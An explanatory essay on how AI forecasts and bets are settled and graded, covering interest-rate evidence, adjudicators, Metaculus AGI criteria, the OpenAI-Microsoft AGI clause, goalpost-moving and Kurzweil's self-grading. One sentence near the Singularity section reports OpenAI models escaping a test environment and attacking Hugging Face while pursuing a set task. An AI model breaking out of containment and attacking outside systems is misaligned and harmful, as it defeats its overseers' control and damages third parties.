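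Yudkowsky argues that traders usually correct a wrong price because they expect others to see the mistake later and move the price their way, which can't happen if AI kills everyone suddenly. A trader who bets on doom dies without a profit if right and gets fired if wrong. On this view, low interest rates show only that traders don't expect most other investors to become convinced of doom in the next few years. A commenter on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* added that no analyst earns anything by finding out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10%.

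The objection is strong if doom comes suddenly but weaker if AI first speeds up growth or causes visible disasters, because interest rates could then rise while traders were still alive to profit. In *On AI and interest rates*, Mowshowitz (2023) thinks even believers have better trades, such as buying companies that would benefit from AI. He put the return on the proposed interest-rate trade at about 10%, though a reader replied that options on rising rates could pay many times the stake. In 2021, Mowshowitz had taken out a 30-year mortgage at a fixed 2.5%, which is a prepaid bet on much better terms than Yudkowsky's. But he chose it mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, and the bank could not have learned his view of AI from it.

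Growth might not lower the value of money if it brings new things worth buying, such as longer life. According to a reply quoted in *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, this is a weakness in the argument from interest rates, but low rates are still evidence that most investors don't expect AGI soon.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026, revised from a 2025 version) examined how bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which four leading companies released major AI models. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mostly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Under the standard theory, good news about AI should have raised yields.

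Taken literally, the theory implies that an average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Extreme outcomes include extinction and an abundance so complete that money has no value. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added up the effects in the 2025 version of the study and found that the releases of 2023 and 2024 would have cut that yearly chance by three points in total. Investors would therefore have had to put the chance at 3% a year or more to begin with, which is a 60% chance over 30 years, and few can have believed that.

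Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI may shift wealth to people who own shares, leaving buyers of safe bonds to expect less, or it may make government debt safer by improving public finances. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a newer paper by Maresca, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. In Maresca's own 2025 model, rates instead rose as people competed for wealth.

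Björkegren also repeated the 2025 analysis with a wider sample of 47 models, including 23 open ones, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one, so the overall effect was close to zero. The two kinds use similar technology, and Björkegren found no meaningful difference in how yields responded to more and less capable models. A trader who bet on higher yields at every release would have lost money on the closed models and made most of it back on the open ones.

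## Who decides when the wording and the intended meaning come apart?

Bond traders can profit without anyone ruling on whether AGI has arrived, but two people with a private bet need an adjudicator. The choice of adjudicator matters most when the bet's wording favours one side and its intended meaning favours the other. If US output per person jumps by 15% because of a war, MacAskill's side wins under the wording, whatever AI can do by then. A human judge could refuse to reward a war boom, but might also be swayed by friendships, opinions or money staked on the result.

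### What each adjudicator gains and risks

| Adjudicator | Example | Gains from the result | Risks from a bad ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official statistic | BEA figures in the August 2026 growth bet | Nothing | Nothing connected with the bet |
| Agreed panel | Marcus and Brundage's bet | Usually nothing, unless members have taken sides in public | Professional reputation |
| Neutral third party | The Long Now Foundation | Half the growth on the stakes, whoever wins | Its name for fairness |
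| Platform staff | Metaculus and Manifold | Nothing directly | Users' trust |
| One of the bettors | Caplan, Litt | The stakes | Personal reputation |

The BEA's statisticians have no reason to favour either bettor, but they won't adjust a figure that fails to measure what the bettors meant. A panel can take that meaning into account, if the bettors can find members they both trust. Many people who know enough about AI to serve on such a panel work for AI companies or have argued about AI in public. The creator of Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* left the verdict to agreement among "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet on those terms, saying such experts are biased.

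A neutral third party avoids that problem but may know no more than the bettors do. The Long Now Foundation has no stake in how Covid-19 began, but Rees and Pinker's bet, which depended on that question, stayed open for years after its deadline.

Platform staff often have to rule on questions that somebody else wrote badly. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* defined AGI with a list of abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience. In November 2025, after trading had begun, a moderator tied the market to another one about the year AGI would arrive. If that other market resolves to no for 2026 and every earlier year, the original market also resolves to no. If it resolves to yes, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty". The edit made a no much easier to settle but didn't specify what would count as a yes.

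AI models have begun to help with rulings too. When Ajeya Cotra graded ten of her own forecasts for Planned Obsolescence in August 2026, she delegated much of the work to two models, Fable and Sol. This is quick and cheap, but bettors would have to trust AI companies' products to judge how good AI has become.

### Letting the other side judge

Holden Karnofsky let his opponent, Bryan Caplan, rule on their bet about world output. Karnofsky wins if it is "plausible — according to Bryan Caplan" that output rose fourfold or halved. This arrangement looks reckless because the ruling is worth $6,000 to Caplan, the sum of the two stakes.

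Karnofsky probably accepted because he wanted to count output that official figures might miss, which required somebody's judgement. An obviously unfair ruling would also spoil Caplan's unbeaten public record, so the bet relies on reputation where an ordinary contract would rely on a court. The loser must concede publicly as well as pay. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated, nobody owes anything, but one of three substitutes chosen by Caplan will still name an official winner.

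The word "plausible" also helps Karnofsky. Suppose Caplan estimates that output reached 3.8 times its 2024 level, but he is unsure how to value what the machines made for themselves. A fourfold rise would then be plausible, and Caplan should pay even though he thinks it probably didn't happen.

Tamay Besiroglu had a different reason to let Daniel Litt judge their bet on mathematics papers. The judge had to decide whether a paper in number theory was good enough for the *Annals*, and Litt was the mathematician of the two. Litt also promised to favour Besiroglu in unclear cases, which further reduced the risk of letting him judge.

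The comments on the Manifold market about Besiroglu's bet show how much the terms left to Litt's judgement. A trader asked whether a single paper would be enough. Besiroglu posted ChatGPT's reading of the terms, and the trader asked why the market's creator was relying on a chatbot. Litt then answered that AI had to be able to do it repeatedly, and that the real question was whether it would surpass top mathematicians. Another trader told him he was "wrong", since the market required only that AI be competitive with them. That reading was closer to the written terms, but, as somebody pointed out, Litt's judgement would settle the matter.

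A judge who wants to look fair may be too generous to the other side. Litt was free to concede early and give up his own stake, but strangers had also traded on the question, and a lenient ruling would penalise those who had relied on the wording. The market on Christiano and Yudkowsky's olympiad bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, had a related weakness, because Yudkowsky could have settled it in his own favour. Christiano's acknowledgement was more convincing because he had lost the bet.

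### The Metaculus questions on general AI

Many people quote two Metaculus questions as forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Each requires a single, unified system to pass four tests, and the easier set is for "weakly general" AI.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test equivalent to the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
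| Knowledge | A strong score on the SAT | At least 75% on every subject in MMLU and 90% on average |
| Reasoning or programming | Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to | At least 90% on interview-level APPS problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari |
| Median forecast, late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

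Both questions were still open when Metaculus showed those medians. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor, counted three of the four weaker tests as passed, according to Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update*. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. This count is generous because it combines results from three separate models instead of one unified system. A later model could presumably pass both the Winograd schemas and the SAT, but the Turing test is harder to settle.

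The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, no longer exists, so Metaculus has to decide which other test is equivalent. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* reconstructs the 2018 format, in which four judges each spent 25 minutes questioning one program and one person. A program had to fool at least half the judges to win silver. GPT-4.5's best-known success came in much shorter games with less practised judges. Even a perfect imitator, which each judge would pick as the human half the time, would win silver in only about 69% of contests.

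*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes the weak AGI question as apparently "resolved in spirit" but still open because of *Montezuma's Revenge*. When the Manifold market on weak AGI opened, forecasters on Metaculus expected the milestone on 18 October 2025. A year after that date, they expected it in September 2027, although AI had improved enormously. The delay may have more to do with one old video game than with general ability. Anthropic's Fable had already finished a *Pokémon* game, and developers have little commercial reason to run the Atari test.

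The question on general AI relies less on a single demonstration. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies its criteria, can be settled in three ways: a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses. In the version that Metaculus (2023) published, the committee voted only if people disputed whether a system qualified. A vote that can settle the question by itself gives the author far more influence, even if everyone acts in good faith. Metaculus also has a council for contested questions, according to Longterm Wiki.

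AI passed similar tests of knowledge and programming in Barnett and Besiroglu's list, so the main obstacles are probably the long Turing test and the model car. By early December 2026, the forecast date in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had moved to 15 April 2030, about seven months earlier than before.

A system could pass all four tests and still disappoint people who expected AGI. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put the chance of this at 76%. However, only a handful took part, and the market's creator will decide what counts as AGI. The wording could also be too strict, since a machine that did every office job would still fail if it could not assemble a toy Ferrari.

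### Betting on what a company announces

Real-money markets usually resolve without a test of the machine. *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a market listed by the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, pays out if a company officially announces that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "near-AGI" and "AGI-like" don't count. In June 2026 traders put the chance of such an announcement before 2029 at 64%, and before 2031 at 73%.

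A clairvoyant could settle most bets on whether a company will claim AGI by reading press releases. But the result would show what the company was willing to say, which also depends on its lawyers, investors and rivals. In October, Metaculus forecasters gave only about a 50% chance that a system would meet the site's general AI criteria, which include building a model car, by the end of 2030. The gap between that forecast and the odds of a company claiming AGI is roughly what one would expect if a company can make the claim without meeting such criteria. A market that counts claims from any company also needs protection against a start-up that buys cheap contracts and then issues a press release claiming AGI.

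The difference between announcing an AGI era and claiming to have built AGI can be small, as statements from late 2026 show. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, reporters asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether the model could herald AGI. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reports that he answered, "I think it might be about this model." He also told the audience, "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, argues that this was a claim about history and that OpenAI never officially declared that it had built AGI. The explicit rule in Solflare's market supports his reading, because Brockman named an era without claiming an achievement.

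Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027 leaves more room for argument. In early June, traders put the chance at 12%. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, which rates the contract's rules, notes that the contract relies on multiple sources without a way to break ties. That gap is serious because headlines about Brockman's remarks, such as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, attributed the "AGI era" to OpenAI itself. Disputes go to a system called UMA, in which holders of a crypto token vote on the answer, and those voters could have bet on the result.

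In November a clip of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spread online as an announcement that AGI had arrived. 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026) explains that he actually said neither AGI nor self-improving AI has a clear line between before and after. If he is right, the date recorded by a market that resolves on an announcement will depend on where a company chooses to draw that line.

### When recognition comes too late

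Careful judges usually recognise an advance late, though an announcement may come too early. JBlack raised the problem of late recognition in reply to someone offering to bet on when Metaculus would recognise superintelligent AI. Suppose such a system exists in 2027, quietly does harder and harder work through 2028 and 2029, and is recognised only in 2030. Everyone would then agree that it had qualified since 2027, but if the bet expired at the end of 2028, the sceptic would already have collected.

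A delay in recognition can have a large effect on the odds. Suppose a believer gives a 25% chance that the system will arrive in 2027 and a 25% chance that it will arrive in 2028, and expects recognition to take a year. An even bet that ends with 2028 would be bad for the believer, who has a 50% chance of being right by then but only a 25% chance of being paid, because a 2028 arrival would be recognised too late.

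Metaculus partly solves this by backdating. Once the judges accept a system, the question resolves to the day somebody first described it in public. That corrects the date of arrival but doesn't help bettors who had already settled. It also leaves out systems that companies kept secret.

Bettors could instead set separate deadlines for the event and the evidence, for example by requiring the system to exist by the end of 2028 but accepting proof until the end of 2031. The sceptic would then wait three more years for the money. JBlack also worried that Metaculus might close or reword the question before 2029, which would hurt the side that needs the question to resolve yes. The person who offered the bet was willing to move the deadline, and to cancel the bet if the criteria changed, unless both sides agreed to continue.

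### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft faced the same problem with billions of dollars at stake. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft, so both companies needed to know when AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the terms through OpenAI's public statements and press reports.

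OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is clearer than "human-level intelligence", but people can still argue about which work counts and what it means to outperform humans at it. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already met the definition, and Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026.

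According to documents reported in December 2024, the companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. AGI would count as achieved once OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Because the systems only had to be capable of generating the profits, somebody would still have had to judge a forecast of future earnings. Profit is also an imperfect measure of generality, since a chatbot might have earned enough without being general, and competition might have kept a highly capable system from doing so.

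Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could declare AGI, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*. OpenAI (2025) then announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft appeared to have won substantial concessions, according to Nolan (2025) in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*.

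The panel removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but any decision would still have been worth a great deal of money to one side. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. It would have owed Microsoft another $2 billion for every $10 billion of revenue it earned while the experts deliberated. OpenAI also did not say in its announcement who would choose the experts or what standard of proof they would apply.

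In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they apparently dropped both. Under OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI's payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to models and products lasts through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect.

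The companies replaced a condition that experts could dispute with dates and a sum of money. They have not said whether they did so because AGI is hard to recognise, and they had other commercial reasons to loosen the partnership. They could make this change because they mainly wanted to divide revenue, whereas bettors who did the same would no longer be betting on AGI.

### Exact wording or discretion

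Exact wording lets both sides predict how the bet will be settled, but it may reward an event neither of them cared about. Discretion can correct for that, at the cost of a ruling that the loser may reject. The errors also affect the two sides differently. Suppose someone gives Karnofsky's conditions only a 10% chance of being met. At his odds, which require 17%, this person should refuse his side of the bet. If the adjudicator picks the wrong winner one time in ten, however, the chance of being paid becomes:

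0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

The bet is now slightly favourable. Random errors help whoever backs the less likely result, because that side has more chances to win by mistake than to lose by mistake. They also make the outcome weaker evidence for either side's theory.

Bettors can reduce both kinds of error by using an exact condition for ordinary cases and giving a judge discretion over a short list of exceptions. Before signing, they can ask the judge to rule on imaginary cases, such as a boom caused by war, a capable system that its developer never released, or a machine that passes every test except the Atari game. If the rulings surprise either side, the bettors can change the terms before anyone knows who would benefit. Karnofsky and Caplan did some of this when they discussed machines building things in outer space. For a case that neither of them imagined, Karnofsky will have to rely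 on what Caplan finds plausible.

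## Do forecasters and sceptics change their criteria after the fact?

A signed bet fixes its terms before anyone knows the result, but most forecasts of the Singularity have no contract, so forecasters can decide later what they meant. Their opponents call this moving the goalposts, which means changing what counts as success or failure after evidence has come in. DeBoer cited goalpost-moving as his reason for betting on economic statistics. But people use the phrase for four different things, each of which can be reasonable.

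| What changes | Example | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| The date | A forecaster moves a milestone from 2027 to 2029 | New evidence has arrived, and the old date stays on the record |
| The definition | "AGI" comes to mean AI that can do office work, not all work | Everyone hears of the change while the result is still open |
| The grading | "Computers in clothing" counts as true because people keep phones in their pockets | A reader with no stake would take the words the same way |
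| The test | A critic stops treating chess as a sign of intelligence after a computer wins | The critic explains what the win showed and names a new test |

In most cases, a change of criteria is fair if the person announced it, explained it, and made it before anyone knew the outcome. Marcus and Brundage did all three when they made their mathematics task easier. A forecaster who lets a deadline pass and then says the words had a looser meaning has made the change too late, however good the explanation.

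A forecaster can pass this check every time and still never be wrong, by moving the date back shortly before each deadline. A receding date doesn't prove bad faith, though. Someone who gives the Singularity a 6.1% chance every year always puts even odds on it happening within 11 years, so their median date moves back one year for each year without a Singularity. Forecasters who take their date from a trend, as Kurzweil does, don't have this excuse, because their date shouldn't change while the trend is on schedule.

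### Kurzweil grades his own predictions

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. After 2009 ended, a blogger listed seven predictions that seemed wrong. According to the journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions for that year and that 102 were entirely or "essentially" correct. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, published that October, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions instead, and graded 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and three as wrong.

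"Essentially correct" meant that a prediction would probably come true within a couple of years. Kurzweil argued that his critics had accused him of being out by decades or centuries, never by a few years. He used his bet against Kapor as an example. In a film he was making, a computer character called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kapor collects the money, but Kurzweil thought his own vision would still be essentially correct.

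That is a fair point about who understood the technology better, and Kurzweil was honest in accepting that he would lose the bet. But Kapor's written prediction covered only the years to 2029, and in the film it comes true exactly. Kurzweil also introduced the extra category after 2009 ended, and its allowance grew from a couple of years for most of the 2009 predictions to four years for Ramona.

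Many of the grades depend on the meaning of one word. Kurzweil had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard. Nearly every laptop had a keyboard, so he counted music players and cameras as portable computers. He had predicted computers "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and his evidence included a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also stood by a prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, though he cited analysts who expected one important type to reach 6% of the market by 2015.

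A good test of such loose readings, from IEEE Spectrum, is whether the prediction had already come true when Kurzweil made it. In a February 2005 talk, he said that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be so small. If a smartphone counts as a computer that has disappeared, this had already happened when he spoke, because BlackBerry phones had been on sale since 2002.

### What the volunteers found

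Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University, wanted people other than Kurzweil to grade the predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". Nine people did this for him directly, and one of them marked all 172. A second group took part through a volunteering site called Youtopia. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions with 34 volunteers, and told them to ignore anything the pandemic had changed.

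| Graded by | Year predicted | Statements | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

Part of the gap comes from how people count predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so the passage scored 50% even though its only bold claim had failed.

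However, counting can't explain most of the gap. Even if Armstrong's list were Kurzweil's list plus 25 statements that all turned out false, Kurzweil's 127 successes would still make up 74% of the 172.

The rest comes from words like "common" and "typical", from disagreement about the facts, and from how charitable the grader is. A commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that volunteers might not know how widely the newest gadgets had spread, and that Kurzweil might overestimate it. Another reader, who accepted a prediction only if every part of it was right, put Kurzweil's score at 10 to 20%. In the 2019 exercise, the volunteers disagreed most over whether computing was now so widespread that a student without a computer was "rarely an issue". They were unanimous about only five statements, which all concerned virtual reality and were all false.

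These scores don't make Kurzweil a bad forecaster, since random guesses about life ten years ahead would do far worse. Armstrong called him an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. But nobody knows what an informed person would have scored in 1999 by predicting the obvious. Kurzweil's most accurate prediction for 2019 was that a human underclass would still exist. Many of the predictions also depend on the same trends in computer hardware, so the 172 statements provide much less evidence than 172 independent forecasts would.

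An admirer of Kurzweil cited a Wikipedia list of his predictions in support of the 86% figure. The software engineer Dan Luu checked the list and judged 7% of the predictions accurate. Luu also noted that in 2001 Kurzweil expected medicine, within ten years, to add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 Kurzweil had changed the date to 2029, a delay of 18 years in the space of 15. But his dates for the Turing test and the Singularity have stayed at 2029 and 2045 for two decades.

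### Has the Singularity already begun?

A forecaster who says the event has already started needs no date. In June 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Altman said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and that Elon Musk wrote much the same on X. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reported that on 6 December Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity".

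The terms "event horizon" and "singularity" come from the physics of black holes, where a traveller crosses the event horizon before reaching the singularity. Altman's statements of June 2025 and December 2026 are therefore consistent. But being in the Singularity in July is inconsistent with being on the eve of it in December, unless the word has changed its meaning.

Reporters defined the singularity in several ways. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) called it a threshold at which AI can improve itself. Altman had a reasonable case under that definition, since METR later estimated that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. For Sanders, it is the point at which AI advances so fast that people can no longer control or understand it. Altman's case was much weaker under this one, because OpenAI could still shut down its models after they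 escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face earlier that July. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, added that the models were trying to finish a task people had set and had not chosen their own goals.

The claim in Altman's 2025 essay is hard to refute because it fits so many futures. He wrote that the 2030s may not be wildly different in the most important ways, but probably will be in other very important ways. He expected progress to look vertical to people looking ahead and flat to people looking back. He also expected wonders to become routine, so public indifference would be consistent with the claim. The essay does rule out a long halt in AI progress and continued scarcity of intelligence and energy in the 2030s.

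It also contains two forecasts for particular years. Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and the mathematical results of that year proved him right. He wrote that 2027 "may" bring robots that do tasks in the real world. This is a weak forecast because "may" allows for either outcome. The task is also undefined, and factory robots have welded cars since the 1960s, so on a loose reading the prediction had come true decades before he made it.

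In December 2026 Altman revised his economic forecast. The essay had said that the world would get much richer very quickly, but he now said that AI would lower prices so much that GDP might fall even as life became far better. This revision passes the check because he made it publicly, gave his reason, and did so before anyone knew what output would do. It also means that Moll could win his bet against 15% growth without proving Altman wrong. Altman suggested the end of the common cold as an alternative sign to look for, but he gave no date.

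### Tests that stop counting

Sceptics make forecasts too, even when they present them as criticism. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on AI research alongside Kurzweil's predictions.

The usual complaint about sceptics is that they stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a computer can do it, which is known as the "AI effect". The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. By that definition nothing a machine has done can count as intelligence, so anyone who used it could never lose an argument about whether machines are intelligent or learn anything from one.

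The best-known case concerns chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program could beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in February 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought, and now realised that it didn't.

He announced and explained this change, but only after the evidence had come in. His conclusion was still right, because Deep Blue could only play chess, and its strength showed that a machine could master the game without general intelligence. The sceptics' standard reply, that the early tests were poor measures, is therefore correct about chess.

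"No machine will do this without general intelligence" is a claim about the world, so a critic who has been wrong about several tasks should remember those failed forecasts and be less confident about the next one. If narrow systems have done five such tasks out of five, and the critic started with no other information, a rule devised by the mathematician Laplace gives a rough estimate of six in seven for the chance that a narrow system will also do the sixth. Believers should learn from this record too, because if narrow systems keep passing the tests, passing the sixth is poor evidence of general intelligence.

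Sceptics can avoid the charge of changing their criteria by stating in advance which achievements would not change their minds. Kapor did this in 2002 when he accepted that a machine might win *Jeopardy!*, so he did not have to retract anything when IBM's Watson won in 2011.

Making a bad forecast is also different from changing the criteria afterwards. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Marcus was wrong, but he would be changing his criteria only if he now said that mathematics had never mattered.

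Asking for more is also fair. Altman observed that people quickly go from amazement that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. People who wonder about the novel can still agree that the paragraph was good.

### Forecasts that their authors grade

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a prominent sceptic about the speed of AI progress, has made it hard for himself to change his criteria. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, running up to 2050. He began grading them a year later in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) and has continued every January. He predicted that each event would happen by a given date, no earlier than a given date, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as ending on 31 December 2049. That end date makes even the "not in my lifetime" predictions testable,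 because a single counterexample by then would refute one. Brooks keeps the original dates in one column and adds dated comments in another, so readers can see what he said and when.

Believers have a comparable example in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and reaches superintelligence within three years. In February 2026 the group compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the forecast pace. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed 20 months after publication would take about 31 months (20 ÷ 0.65).

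One of the worst scores was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up programmers. The authors had overestimated it at the start. After they published, a METR study found that experienced developers had worked more slowly with AI. The authors graded themselves against the corrected figure, even though this lowered their score.

Later in 2026 they raised the estimate to between 70 and 90% of the forecast pace and moved their dates for advanced AI slightly earlier. They calculated that AI would be able to take over the work of a company's programmers in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the forecast pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

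The two grades don't measure quite the same thing. For the second, Kokotajlo and his colleagues dropped some predictions that had expired and split uplift into separate figures for public and internal AI systems. They also made clear that their dates now assume companies develop AI as fast as technically possible, whereas earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for government action and other delays. They announced and explained these changes while the main outcome was still open, so they pass the check. But the last change makes their dates harder to refute. If the milestones don't arrive in time, they can reply that governments or companies slowed development, and somebody would have to judge whether that was true.

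Measuring forecasts by a single figure for pace also counts every failure as a delay, even though a forecast about a government's decision may never come true. For example, the scenario predicted that the Chinese government would bring the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, and its authors concede that this apparently didn't happen.

Even the phrase "on pace" can be ambiguous. In the authors' original model, progress at the scenario's speed would let AI complete coding tasks of about three working weeks, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. In their newer model, the figure was about a year. Todd's forecast for METR's version of this measure was six hours, and in October he thought it was on track. AI is therefore far behind the scenario on this measure by either model. The authors have since come to rely mainly on uplift for their dates. They had also scored badly on uplift,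 which counts against the suspicion that they were dropping an awkward test.

### Too slow or too early?

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, but Todd found that most forecasts over the previous 18 months had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who had expected the company heads' six-month predictions to take between six and 18 months to come true would have done quite well.

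| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes with 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
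| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. He had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

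Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast halfway between the old and new trends in case the new one didn't last. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. Low scores grow proportionally, so the same progress that doubles a score from 2% to 4% would take a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%.

The forecasts are weaker evidence than they appear because they are closely related, and one burst of progress could make nearly all of them too low at once. Forecasters did well outside the benchmarks. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there has been none. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may even be too high.

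A smaller record shows the opposite pattern. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 12 of the loudest public predictions about AI. By 15 August five had reached a verdict. The prediction of a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad came true, and the other four had all been too early:

- AI would make radiologists obsolete.
- AI would write 90% of code in 2025.
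- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The last verdict is open to dispute, since Altman wrote in June 2025 that agents able to do "real cognitive work" had already arrived.

The form of these predictions determines which errors a grader can find. A forecast that AI will do something by 2025 can fail only by being too early. If it happens in 2022, the grader records a success, although the forecaster may have been much too cautious. Brooks's "no earlier than" forecasts have the opposite bias, because they can fail only if his date was too late. Forecasts of a number, such as a test score at the end of 2026, can be too high or too low, so Todd's comparison is better evidence about the direction of forecasters' errors. The Ledger also selected high-profile predictions, and cautious predictions rarely get much attention.

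Since 2025, forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve, but predictions of how AI will change work and daily life have more often been too early. Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality are one example. Another is from 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. AI can now read many kinds of scan very well, but hospitals are still hiring radiologists.
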